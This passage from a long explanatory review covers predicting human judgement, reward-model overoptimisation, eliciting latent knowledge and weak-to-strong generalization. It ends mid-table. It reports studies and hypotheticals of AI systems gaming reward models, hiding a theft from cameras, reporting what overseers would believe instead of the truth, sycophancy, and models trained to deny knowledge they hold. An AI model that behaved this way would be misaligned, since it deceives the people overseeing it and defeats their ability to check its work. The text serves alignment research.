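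The study had more than 800 volunteers and two tasks. In the estimation task, people judged without looking anything up whether one quantity was smaller than another, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg. In the political task, they judged whether a statement by an American politician or journalist was true, and could search the web. They gave every answer as a probability.

| | Estimation | Political statements |
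|---|---|---|
| Time for the fast judgement | 15 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Extra time for the medium judgement | 60 seconds | 90 seconds |
| Extra time for the slow judgement | 180 seconds | 360 seconds |
| Questions | 2,379 | 1,769 |
| Participants | 619 | 594 |
| Judgements | 18,577 | 7,974 |

Evans and colleagues then tested several algorithms on slow judgements that were not in the training data. Most used collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's answer from the answers of similar people, as a film website does with ratings. Another, a Bayesian regression, combined everyone's answers to the same question. It used how answers changed over time but ignored the question's wording and who was answering. The table shows the mean squared error when the training data included all the other slow judgements and when 97% of them were hidden.

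| Method | Estimation, all | Estimation, 3% | Political, all | Political, 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian regression | 0.098 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
| Filtering by a few shared patterns | 0.102 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.127 |
| Filtering by most similar people | 0.115 | 0.134 | 0.127 | 0.133 |
| Filtering with a neural network | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.129 |
| Always 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 |

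Even the best predictions were poor. Their typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) was 31 percentage points on the estimation task and 35 on political statements, compared with 37 on both for always guessing 50%. The algorithms had little information about the person's first reaction, because the researchers removed the medium judgement for every test case and the fast judgement for about 80% of them.

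Hiding most of the slow judgements did only modest damage, but Evans and colleagues warned that their dataset was a poor test of whether quick judgements are a good substitute for slow ones. Slow judgements were more accurate than fast ones, though by less than the researchers had hoped. Participants could also stop early, so a judgement labelled slow might have taken only 30 seconds.

The data were also too noisy to show how individuals differ. Half the participants answered five questions or fewer, and the researchers couldn't rule out that the best two-thirds were all equally skilled. The questions varied greatly in difficulty, but there were too few of them for the algorithms of the time to learn which ones people find hard. The regression succeeded while ignoring both people and wording, which is further evidence of these problems.

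Evans and colleagues also tested a method that was given the correct answers and predicted, for each statement, the average response to true statements or to false ones. Its error on political statements was 0.112, lower than that of any real algorithm, so a system with more factual knowledge could have predicted people better. The team's attempts to train language models on such a small dataset failed, but today's models have learned far more about whales and American politics, so the 2018 results probably underestimate what is now possible.

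The researchers suggested that a better test would use tasks that reward extra work, collect more answers from each person, and ask for richer responses than a single probability. They also suggested questions with no objectively correct answer. They had tried asking researchers how useful a machine-learning paper was for their own work, but too few volunteers took part. Such questions are closer to what an approval-directed agent needs, because Hugh's rating depends on what he wants as well as on the facts. The longest judgements in the experiment took eight minutes, so it couldn't test Taylor's argument about two weeks of research.

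### Opinions after deliberation

Deliberative polls give examples of more considered opinions. *DeliberationBench* (2026), which uses these polls to judge how language models influence people's views, describes the method, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed at Stanford in the 1980s. A random sample of citizens answers a survey and receives balanced information about the issues. The participants then discuss the issues in small groups, question competing experts and answer the survey again. The average opinion often changes substantially, so a system that perfectly predicts current public opinion could still predict poorly what the public would think after deliberation.

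Individual changes can be much larger than the change in the average. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) analysed three large deliberative polls and found that participants changed their positions relative to one another instead of simply moving together. In one poll, disagreement increased on 9% of the questions.

Suppose 50 people out of 100 support a policy before deliberation and 60 support it afterwards. If ten opponents changed their minds and nobody else did, people's first answers correctly predict 90 of the 100 final answers. If 30 opponents became supporters and 20 supporters became opponents, the totals are the same but the first answers correctly predict only 50. So here too, predicting a group accurately doesn't guarantee predicting its members accurately.

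*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tests whether language models can simulate deliberation. It builds simulated citizens from the participants in a 2017 South Korean poll on whether to finish two nuclear reactors, takes them through the same surveys and deliberation, and compares each stage with the real panel's answers. It also separates the effect of discussion from other apparent changes of opinion, because a simulated citizen might change its answer the second time regardless of what the others argued. To learn whether such a simulation could stand in for a particular overseer, researchers would also have to compare each simulated participant's final opinion with that of the person it represents.

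## Reward models: predicted approval as a training target

Developers already train AI systems on predicted human judgements, though mostly on quick ones. People compare pairs of chatbot answers and choose the better one, and a reward model learns to predict these choices from many thousands of examples. The chatbot is then trained to write answers that the reward model predicts people will approve of. Reward models are the most widely used predictors of human judgement in AI training. The method resembles Christiano's approval-directed agent, so experiments with reward models give some evidence of what happens when a system searches for whatever a predictor rates highly.

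### From comparisons to a score

A reward model usually starts as a language model. Developers replace its last layer, which predicts words, with one that outputs a single number, the reward. If answers A and B to the same request have rewards r(A) and r(B), the Bradley–Terry formula, published in 1952, converts them into a probability:

**probability that a person prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))**

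Suppose A has a reward of 1.5 and B a reward of 0.5. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 73%. The log loss is 0.31 nats if the person chooses A and 1.31 if they choose B. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss, which is lowest at a difference of 1 if 73% of people choose A, and at 2.2 if 90% do.

Adding 10 to every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between rewards matter. A standard reward model receives no information about who is judging, so it predicts the choices of a group. It can't distinguish a pair on which 27% of people firmly prefer B from one on which each person would choose B 27% of the time.

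The policy is the model that learns from the rewards. In reinforcement learning, training repeatedly changes the policy to make high-reward answers more likely. Best-of-n selection is simpler and leaves the policy unchanged. The policy writes n answers to each request, and the user receives the one with the highest reward.

### Which judgements improve with scale

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell and colleagues, 2021) compared models that learn to score answers with models that learn to imitate good ones. Scoring worked much better on tasks where quality varies by degree, such as summarising, but made little difference where an answer is simply right or wrong. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) trained seven reward models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters on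 crowdworkers' choices. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of both model size and the amount of data.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, tested this on a much larger scale. They took 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, treated the one with more net votes as the preferred answer, and trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The results depended on the kind of judgement:

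- Models of every size got steadily better at rejecting answers with planted errors, and answers that were well written but irrelevant or incomplete.
- On questions with a correct answer, such as mathematics and coding, the smallest model didn't improve on any test and the largest improved on all of them.
- On subjective judgements, such as which chatbot answer a visitor to a public website preferred, more training data didn't help models of any size.

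Wang and colleagues also trained the models further on other preference datasets. The table shows accuracy after training on the largest, which has about 800,000 pairs. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| What the model has to identify | 7 billion parameters | 72 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot answer a person chose | 66.8% | 68.9% |
| The answer GPT-4 judged more helpful | 79.3% | 80.9% |
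| The correct answer in mathematics | 80.2% | 83.0% |
| The correct answer to a difficult knowledge question | 70.3% | 79.3% |
| The sound answer, when the other is polished but wrong | 85.7% | 87.5% |

A tenfold increase in model size improved predictions of people's choices by only 2 percentage points, compared with 9 points for the knowledge questions. Wang and colleagues attribute some of the difference to style. Early in training, the model was right on 82% of pairs where the preferred answer was longer, but on only 57% of the others. It learned to rely less on length, while many of the people and AI systems that judged the test answers still favored longer and more heavily formatted ones. After the researchers adjusted for style, the 72-billion-parameter model predicted people's choices better than the 7-billion-parameter one, but more training data still didn't help.

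Later results are mixed too. *RM-R1* (2025) cites two families of reward models in which versions with 7 or 8 billion parameters outperformed those with 20 or 27 billion. Its own models, which write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, improved steadily as their size increased from 7 to 32 billion parameters. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025), the loss on held-out data fell smoothly as model size and computation increased. But a lower loss doesn't guarantee better predictions of what people like. In WorldPM, the training loss kept falling while scores on the subjective tests stayed flat.

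Accuracy also depends on the subject. *DualEval* (2026) measured how often two reward models picked the answer that people had voted for. A company's private model did so on 87.5% of mathematics questions but only 74% of coding and general ones. A public model did so on 71% of mathematics questions, 57% of coding questions and 60% of general ones. The samples were small, with 120 to 376 pairs of answers per subject, and left out ties.

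### Is agreement between people a ceiling?

Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons. A reward model can be right more often than that. Their largest one learned only from the crowdworkers' choices, but it agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. A model trained on many people's choices can average out individual quirks and careless mistakes.

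As with the repeat rates in the first section, a predictor that always picks the more popular answer can be right more often than people agree with each other. If opinion is equally lopsided on every pair, 63% agreement means this predictor is right about 76% of the time. If everyone agrees on 26% of pairs and splits evenly on the rest, it is right 63% of the time. These are the two extremes, so 63% agreement only shows that the best possible accuracy is between 63% and about 76% for a predictor that doesn't know who is judging. A predictor that knows something about the particular judge could do better.

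A person's agreement with their own earlier choices has similar problems. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to their own past questions, one written with access to facts about them and one without. Ten of them repeated some comparisons three days later and chose the same answer 68% of the time, or 74% for choices they had originally marked as strong preferences. A small statistical model predicted strong preferences with 72.8% accuracy, while general-purpose reward models given the same personal facts averaged 58.8%. The 74% comes from only 46 comparisons, so the true repeat rate could easily be anywhere from 60% to 84%, which is too wide a range to tell whether the small model has nearly reached the ceiling.

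Reward models make some errors that inconsistent human judgments don't explain. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) examined the 50 questions from a standard benchmark that ten leading reward models most often got wrong. Three doctoral students judged each question, and their majority vote matched the benchmark's answer 98% of the time. People could reliably identify the better of the two answers, so the reward models' mistakes on these questions were modelling errors.

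Developers can also raise agreement by changing whose judgement they predict. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) notes that OpenAI selected annotators partly for their agreement with its own researchers. This gives cleaner data, but a reward model trained on it predicts the judgement of a narrower group of people. Careful instructions also help, but *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that some preferences remain ill-defined, or vary from person to person, even under a detailed protocol.

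### When the policy starts to exploit the reward model

A reward model's accuracy is usually an average over pairs of ordinary answers. Training pushes the policy towards answers with unusually high rewards, where that average may not apply. Bai and colleagues found that accuracy fell when they looked only at pairs in which both answers scored highly. This is partly because two good answers are harder to tell apart, and partly because the training data contained few answers that good.

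The resulting problem, which researchers call overoptimisation, is that the predicted reward keeps rising while the answers get worse. Askell and colleagues saw an early sign of it when they used reward models to pick working computer code. Choosing from more candidates sometimes made the chosen program less likely to work. Bai and colleagues found that some of their chatbots learned to recommend therapy or other professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers thought they had optimised too much for harmless answers and too little for helpful ones.

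To measure overoptimisation, researchers need to know the true quality of many answers, and asking people is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller "proxy" models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict those labels, then optimised a policy against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

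They measured how far the policy had moved with the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the first section, taking the new policy's probabilities as p and the original policy's as q. Since this divergence grows with the square of a small change, they used its square root:

**d = √KL(new policy ‖ original policy)**

For best-of-n selection, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, with a natural logarithm. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives a divergence of 5.9 nats, so d is 2.4.

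The gold score rose at first and then fell. Gao and colleagues found that these curves fitted it well:

**best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)**

**reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)**

The score starts at zero for the original policy. α describes how quickly optimisation improves the answers at first, and β how strongly the reward model's errors reduce the improvement later. Both constants depend on the reward model and the optimisation method. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed that it predicted results up to n = 60,000. The curve for reinforcement learning is probably inaccurate very close to d = 0, where its slope would be infinite.

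### A worked peak

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the score is α²/(4β). With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers. A better reward model might halve β to 0.1, which would move the peak to d = 5, or about 200 billion answers.

| Answers to choose from | d | Gold score with β = 0.2 | Gold score with β = 0.1 |
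|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.90 | 1.04 |
| 100 | 1.9 | 1.18 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 1.25 | 1.84 |
| 10,000 | 2.9 | 1.22 | 2.04 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.6 | 1.02 | 2.30 |

The two reward models perform almost equally well when there are ten answers to choose from. With a million answers, one gives more than twice the improvement of the other, and the worse one would have done better with only a hundred.

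For reinforcement learning, the score peaks at β × d when d = e^(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is 1.79 at d = 4.5, and the score returns to zero at d = 12.2. Beyond that, the policy is worse than before training. Values of d can't be compared between the two methods, because reinforcement learning moves the policy much further for the same improvement.

### Why the score falls

Random error alone wouldn't produce a peak. Suppose a reward is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Answers that score 4 points above average will then be only 2 points better than average, but a higher reward still means a better answer on average. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were better in every training example, the reward model may learn that longer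 is always better, and the policy will eventually write answers that are much too long.

In one such failure, Bai and colleagues' reward model strongly preferred a fluent but inaccurate explanation of American presidential elections to an honest "I don't know". Researchers had written both answers by hand, while the reward model had learned only from answers written by AI systems. The model scored 86% on the whole benchmark, above the human average of 75%, so its overall accuracy did not reveal this mistake.

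Optimisation selects answers that the reward model rates highly, whether they are good or merely overrated, so a longer search finds more of the reward model's mistakes, as it did for Christiano's agent Arthur. In best-of-n selection, choosing from n answers can make any kind of answer at most n times as likely. If one ordinary answer in 10,000 is harmful but has an extremely high reward, a system that chooses from 1,000 answers will pick a harmful one 9.5% of the time. A test on 1,000 ordinary pairs would probably include no such answer. To keep harmful choices below 1%, the developer needs fewer than one such answer in 100 × n. The accuracy required therefore increases with the amount of optimisation, so no single level is enough for every system.

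### Larger reward models and more data

Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models led to higher peaks and less overoptimisation. For reinforcement learning, α hardly changed as the reward model grew, while β fell smoothly. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons; with fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

The size of the policy mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters improved less than one with 1.2 billion because it started better, but both peaked at about the same distance from their starting points. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes. They also warned that their policies were not capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the curves might not hold for policies that were.

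Overoptimisation doesn't require a separate reward model either. Some methods train the policy directly on people's comparisons, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve fits these methods too. In those experiments, a model with 6.9 billion parameters overoptimised less than one with 1 billion, according to *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026).

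Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied the effect of data more closely. If M is the number of comparisons and K the divergence the developer allows, they argue that the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

**√min(log M, K)**

The smaller of K and log M sets the limit. When K is small, the policy can't move far enough to use everything the reward model has learned. When K is larger than log M, further optimisation has no more information to exploit and risks exploiting the reward model's errors. Experiments tested the effect of M using 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The formula explained 95–99% of the variation in the peak score, even when random noise had reversed a third of the labels. But for the smallest proxies, log M without the square root fitted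 about equally well.

If the formula is right, the benefit of more data grows very slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40%, and doubling its value at 600 would take about 130 billion comparisons. But the theory may underestimate real reward models. It assumes that the quality of each answer is independent of the quality of every other answer, so comparisons provide no information about answers that nobody has compared. A reward model built from a language model already contains a good deal of information about what people like, and can generalise from one answer to another.

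### A more accurate judge can be a worse teacher

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, tested directly whether the more accurate of two reward models trains the better policy. Their reward models, which they call judges, were language models that read two short stories and named the better one. Some gave only a verdict, while others reasoned first. The researchers trained judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to match a 32-billion-parameter gold judge, which had learned from votes on Reddit.

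The judges that reasoned were more accurate at every size, but in seven of eight comparisons, the gold judge gave higher peak ratings to policies trained with judges that gave only a verdict. The average difference was equivalent to winning about 67% of head-to-head comparisons. In a separate experiment, training with a judge that had 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than training with a later version of the same judge that had 82.3% accuracy. Larger judges generally produced better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy.

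The gold judge may have favoured judges like itself, since it also gave verdicts without reasoning. A different model compared 80 pairs of stories and preferred the one from the verdict-only group in 42, close to the 40 expected by chance. Policies with high gold scores could also write repetitively. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best verdict-only policy began with the same line. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning may not explain the difference in results. Even so, the experiment shows that a reward model can be more accurate than another on a fixed test and still be worse to train with.

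### Penalties for uncertainty

One possible remedy is to lower the reward when the prediction is uncertain. Suppose one answer has a predicted reward of 2 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and another has a predicted reward of 3 with a standard deviation of 1.5. If the developer subtracts one standard deviation from each, the first scores higher, at 1.7 to 1.5. This makes the policy less likely to learn to produce strange answers whose high predicted rewards may be wrong, provided that the reward model assigns those answers high uncertainty.

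It is difficult to guarantee that a reward model will be uncertain when its predictions are wrong. The models in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) output both a mean and a standard deviation, and learn from pairs that several people have judged. The standard deviation mainly reflects how much people disagree. It can be small for an answer that everyone in the training data would have liked, even if that answer contains a kind of flaw the model has never seen. Similarly, in Yudkowsky's barrels example, a long run of red balls makes the predictor confident just before it is wrong.

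Developers can instead train several reward models and distrust an answer if their scores differ. This works best when the models make different mistakes. If each of five models independently overrates 1% of answers, all five will overrate the same answer only once in 10 billion cases, but if they share their mistakes, all five will overrate the same 1% of answers. Bai and colleagues trained two reward models on separate halves of their data and optimised a policy against one of them. The scores diverged as training went on, so the second model detected some of the overoptimisation, but they cautioned that it might have missed errors common to both. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in the title of a 2023 paper, which Aouad and colleagues cite, that such ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

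### Fresh labels

Developers can also ask people to judge the policy's new answers and retrain the reward model on their judgments. Bai and colleagues did this about once a week for five weeks, which gave the reward model many more high-quality answers to learn from. This method is the most direct remedy because it adds data about the answers that optimisation has made common.

Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit with their formula. If the developer divides the same total distance, d, into k rounds and retrains the reward model before each one, the final score increases by

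**β × d × log k**

In the earlier example, with β = 0.4 and d = 4.5, two rounds would raise the score from 1.79 to about 3.0, and four rounds would raise it to about 4.3. Each further gain of about that size requires doubling the number of rounds. This assumes that the reward model is equally good in every round and that the distances add up, but there is little evidence for either assumption. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also describes the gains from repeated retraining as diminishing.

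Fresh labels also have to be accurate. In Askell and colleagues' study, people's ratings rose steadily with model size up to 13 billion parameters, but differed little between the 13-billion and 52-billion models. The researchers thought the larger model was better and that hurried workers with little training couldn't tell. More labels from the same people wouldn't fix this, and could teach the policy to exploit the judges' mistakes. Labels can also come too late. A developer can discard a bad answer written during training, but if an agent has already transferred money or deleted files, a new label only helps to prevent the next mistake.

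### Limits on optimisation

The remaining option is to optimise less. Developers often subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the original policy. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. It didn't improve the score at any given distance from the original policy, though they thought this result might depend on their settings.

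A limit helps only if it is set at the right point. In Raychev and colleagues' experiments, one policy trained by a reasoning judge reached a gold score of 803, then fell to 501 by the end of training. A policy trained by a judge with no special training finished at 542. Stopping the first policy's training at its peak would have preserved a large advantage, but finding the peak required the gold judge. With real people, finding it would require regular human ratings throughout training. A limit can also be too strict. In another experiment, with a judge that gave only verdicts, relaxing the limit raised the best gold score from about 380 to over 1,100.

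Aouad and colleagues suggest setting the limit in advance by letting K grow with log M. In best-of-n selection, the number of candidates can then grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. But divergence is an imperfect measure of danger. Gao and colleagues point out that a very small, well-aimed change to a policy could substantially alter its behaviour.

Best-of-n selection limits the risk even from errors nobody has discovered. If the original policy proposes a catastrophic action once in a billion tries, choosing from 100 candidates raises the risk to at most one in 10 million per decision. A system that makes a million decisions a day could then cause a catastrophe about every ten days. A similar error rate would be excellent for a chatbot whose worst answers are only annoying. Choosing from fewer candidates would reduce the risk, but even the original policy alone would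 cause a catastrophe about every three years.

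## Predictors that report what a person would believe

Most of the failures in the last section began when a reward model mispredicted people's judgements. But even a perfect prediction of someone's judgement doesn't help if the evidence has misled that person. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) ask how developers could train an AI system to report what it knows instead of what a person would believe.

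### The diamond and the camera

Their example is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond. It has too much machinery for anyone to work out how to operate it all, so an AI does. The AI's predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera would record next. People judge predicted videos, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the AI searches for actions whose predicted video looks good.

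Some actions produce a good video by keeping the diamond safe. Others might let a thief take it and put a screen in front of the camera that shows the diamond still in place. The two videos can be identical, but to predict correctly that the camera will show a diamond after the theft, the predictor has to account for the screen somewhere in its calculations. Its information about the screen is latent knowledge, which the predictor uses but doesn't output. Extra cameras would help only until the AI found a way to fool all of them.

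A more direct solution is to add a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" Developers would train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that its answers will also be accurate when people can't tell.

### Two reporters with the same score

Training might produce a direct translator, which finds whatever represents the diamond in the predictor's calculations and puts it into words. It might instead produce a human simulator, which works out what a person would conclude from watching the predicted video.

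| What happens | What the video shows | Person's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays put | A diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A thief leaves a bad photograph of it | A bad photograph | No | No | No |
| A thief puts up a perfect screen | A diamond | Yes | No | Yes |

The first three cases could appear in the training data, since people know what happened. Both reporters answer them correctly and have the same loss, so adding more cases like these can't distinguish the reporters. The fourth case would distinguish them, but people would label it "yes", which is the human simulator's answer.

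Mistaken labels therefore favour the simulator. Suppose forgeries fool people in 1% of 10,000 training cases. The direct translator always gives the true answer, so it disagrees with 100 labels, while a perfect simulator matches them all. If the translator stated its answers with 99% confidence, its total log loss would be about 808 bits, compared with zero for the simulator. A training process that minimised the loss plus the length of the reporter's program would then select the simulator even if its program was 800 bits longer than the translator's. With a million labels of the same quality, it could be about 80,000 bits longer, so collecting more data makes the problem worse.

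This applies only to mistakes that a model can predict, because no simulator can foresee a random slip. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that people's inconsistencies in two datasets of human feedback leaned systematically in particular directions. These results suggest that a model could learn some human errors, but they don't show how often people make predictable mistakes about plain facts, because many of the judgements concerned harm and values.

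Better prediction of people makes the simulator more dangerous. A poor simulator might misjudge which tricks people would see through, and so sometimes correctly answer "no" when the diamond had gone. A perfect one answers "yes" after every theft that would fool people, so an AI searching for actions that get a "yes" would have no reason to avoid those thefts. People need more access to what happened behind the screen, because giving the reporter more information about people only improves its simulation of them.

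### Remedies and counterexamples

Christiano and his co-authors test each remedy with a game between a builder, who proposes a way to train the reporter, and a breaker, who describes a possible situation in which that training would produce a human simulator. Any coherent situation, however unlikely, is enough to reject the proposal. They chose this standard because they fear that methods that work on human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, with little warning.

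Some remedies improve the training data. A person could operate the vault herself, try to fool other people, and then label what she really did. This would catch a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer. It wouldn't catch one that simulates an observer who checks for every trick a human could invent, and that reporter would still miss a theft based on physics nobody knows. AI assistants could teach people the physics, but developing an explanation that people can follow might take far more computation than training a network that predicts well. Developers could also search for the model of the world that would best help people predict. That model, however, might contain nothing that people recognise as a diamond, a problem known as ontology mismatch.

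Other remedies penalise features that a human simulator seems likely to have, or reward those of a direct translator:

| Remedy | Why it might work | How a human simulator could survive |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise complicated reporters | A simulator has to contain a model of a person | Translating a very large, alien predictor might be more complicated still |
| Penalise slow reporters | A translator can reuse the predictor's work | Simulating a person may be quick in the training cases |
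| Penalise reporters that wait for the predicted video | The predictor can work out that a theft happened before it works out the whole video | It may be clear that people will be fooled before it is clear whether the theft will happen |
| Penalise inconsistent answers | Answers that a simulator makes up separately may conflict | It can choose answers that pass every check people can apply |
| Reward answers that help another AI | True answers contain useful information | It can hide a code in its answers to questions nobody can check |
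| Require answers to change gradually | A simulator's answer flips once a trick becomes too quick to see | The predictor's own description of the world may change in jumps |
| Train reporters for a series of slightly better predictors | Keeping an honest reporter honest may take only a small change | A better predictor may start using an entirely new way of predicting |

The last three came from a contest that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) held after publishing the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). ARC's *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals, 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. ARC awarded prizes to proposals that survived the counterexamples it had already listed, and then described new ones. It was surprised by the number and quality of the entries, but most of them explored approaches it had also considered.

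Christiano estimated perhaps a 50% chance that a solution exists for even the worst case. Nearly all the counterexamples assume that simulating a person is easier than translating the predictor's knowledge. This assumption may be false for real networks, which have already learned a great deal about diamonds and theft. Researchers can test whether these networks tend to learn the truth or the labeller's mistakes.

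### Strong students of weak supervisors

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI by using a small language model in place of the human. They trained the small model, the supervisor, on correct labels and had it label new examples, with some mistakes. Then they fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct labels. Their score is

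**gap recovered = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − supervisor's accuracy)**

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 70%, and the same large model 80% after training on correct labels, the student has recovered half the gap between 60% and 80%. A student that copied its supervisor exactly would recover none of it.

Students almost always did better than their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, covering subjects such as ethics and common sense, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. On chess puzzles, some students recovered over 40% of the gap when the supervisor was only slightly weaker, but almost none of it with the weakest supervisors. When predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%.

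The students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have copied some mistakes. For example, if a supervisor is right 70% of the time and its student agrees with it 80% of the time, the student must be repeating at least a third of the supervisor's errors. But larger students repeated fewer errors than smaller ones, even though training rewarded them for copying and they had more capacity to do it. This is encouraging, because a good simulator of the supervisor would repeat all its errors.

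Burns and colleagues reduced the copying further by also rewarding the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy rose early in training, then fell as it learned the supervisor's errors, sometimes well before it had seen every example once. With unlimited data, simple fine-tuning should eventually produce a perfect copy of the supervisor.

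Later theory supports this. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) discusses a bound from earlier work:

**student's error ≤ supervisor's error − (disagreement − ε)**

The bound guarantees an improvement only if the student disagrees with its supervisor by more than ε, a correction term that vanishes in the ideal case. *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence* (2025) proves that the student's performance approaches the supervisor's unless developers constrain the optimisation, and *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also warns against excessive training. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) presents a method that avoids training on labels that might do harm. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), a student learns from several weak models at once and usually gives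 most weight to the best one, though developers don't specify which one that is.

### Why human supervisors may be different

These results may not hold when the supervisor is a person. Language models learn by predicting human writing, so they may already represent what people believe, including their mistakes. They have had much less practice at predicting the mistakes of small language models. Burns and colleagues therefore warn that copying the supervisor may be harder to avoid with human supervisors than in their experiments. In early tests, they also found that students generalised better when the supervisor's errors were harder to imitate.

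The evidence from earlier sections is mixed. Centaur shows that fine-tuning can make a model good at predicting human choices, including irrational ones. But almost all of Toubia and colleagues' digital twins answered an obscure factual question correctly, so models don't automatically reproduce human ignorance. Nobody had trained those twins on people's wrong answers, though, which is in effect how developers would train a reporter.

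The tasks may also have been unusually easy for the students, because human writing probably contains the answers to many of the questions. An AI's knowledge of a theft that no human could understand would not come from human writing. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) tested hundreds of checkpoints, which are copies of models saved during training, and found that the ability to outperform a weak supervisor appears quite abruptly as models learn from text. The same text teaches them about people, so further training could make both the truth and the human simulator easier to learn. Burns and colleagues suggest a more direct test, in which primary-school children label the data for a strong model.

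In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) told a model how good its judge was. In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. Correcting a wrong answer earned 1 point. Agreeing with it earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points, depending on the judge's suggestibility, which was stated in a label in the prompt. If the judges were evenly spread over that range, agreeing earned as much on average as correcting, so a model that couldn't see the labels had no incentive to be honest.

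After training, the researchers used a label the model had never seen, for a completely strict judge. The false-positive rate, their measure of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), averaged 21.6%, compared with 47.9% for models trained without labels. Results varied greatly because the model learned to use the label in six of the nine training runs but not in the other three.

Several entrants in the Alignment Research Center's (ARC) contest had proposed a similar method, training on a series of increasingly careful judges and extrapolating to a perfect one. ARC replied that the model might learn how each label was produced, then behave badly when it saw a label that no real judge could have received. The addition test avoids most of this difficulty because its training data already included judges strict enough to make honesty the better strategy, and the researchers knew all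 the answers.

Other researchers look for the knowledge inside the model. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites experiments in which simple classifiers recovered correct answers from a model's internal activity even when its output was wrong. Its method trains a second personality within the model to report what the first one knows. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to act on a fact, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. They extracted the secret most effectively by writing the beginning of the model's reply and letting the model finish it. These tests are useful because the researchers know the secret and can check the answer, but that also makes them easier than the SmartVault, where people might not recognise the truth.

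### Approval without correctness

Training on human feedback can already raise approval without making answers more correct. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied this with two models of about 7 billion parameters each, small for the time. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, described in the last section.) One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. Thirty-five people had 3 minutes to judge each answer, and 10 computing or electronics students had 10 minutes to judge each program.

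| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
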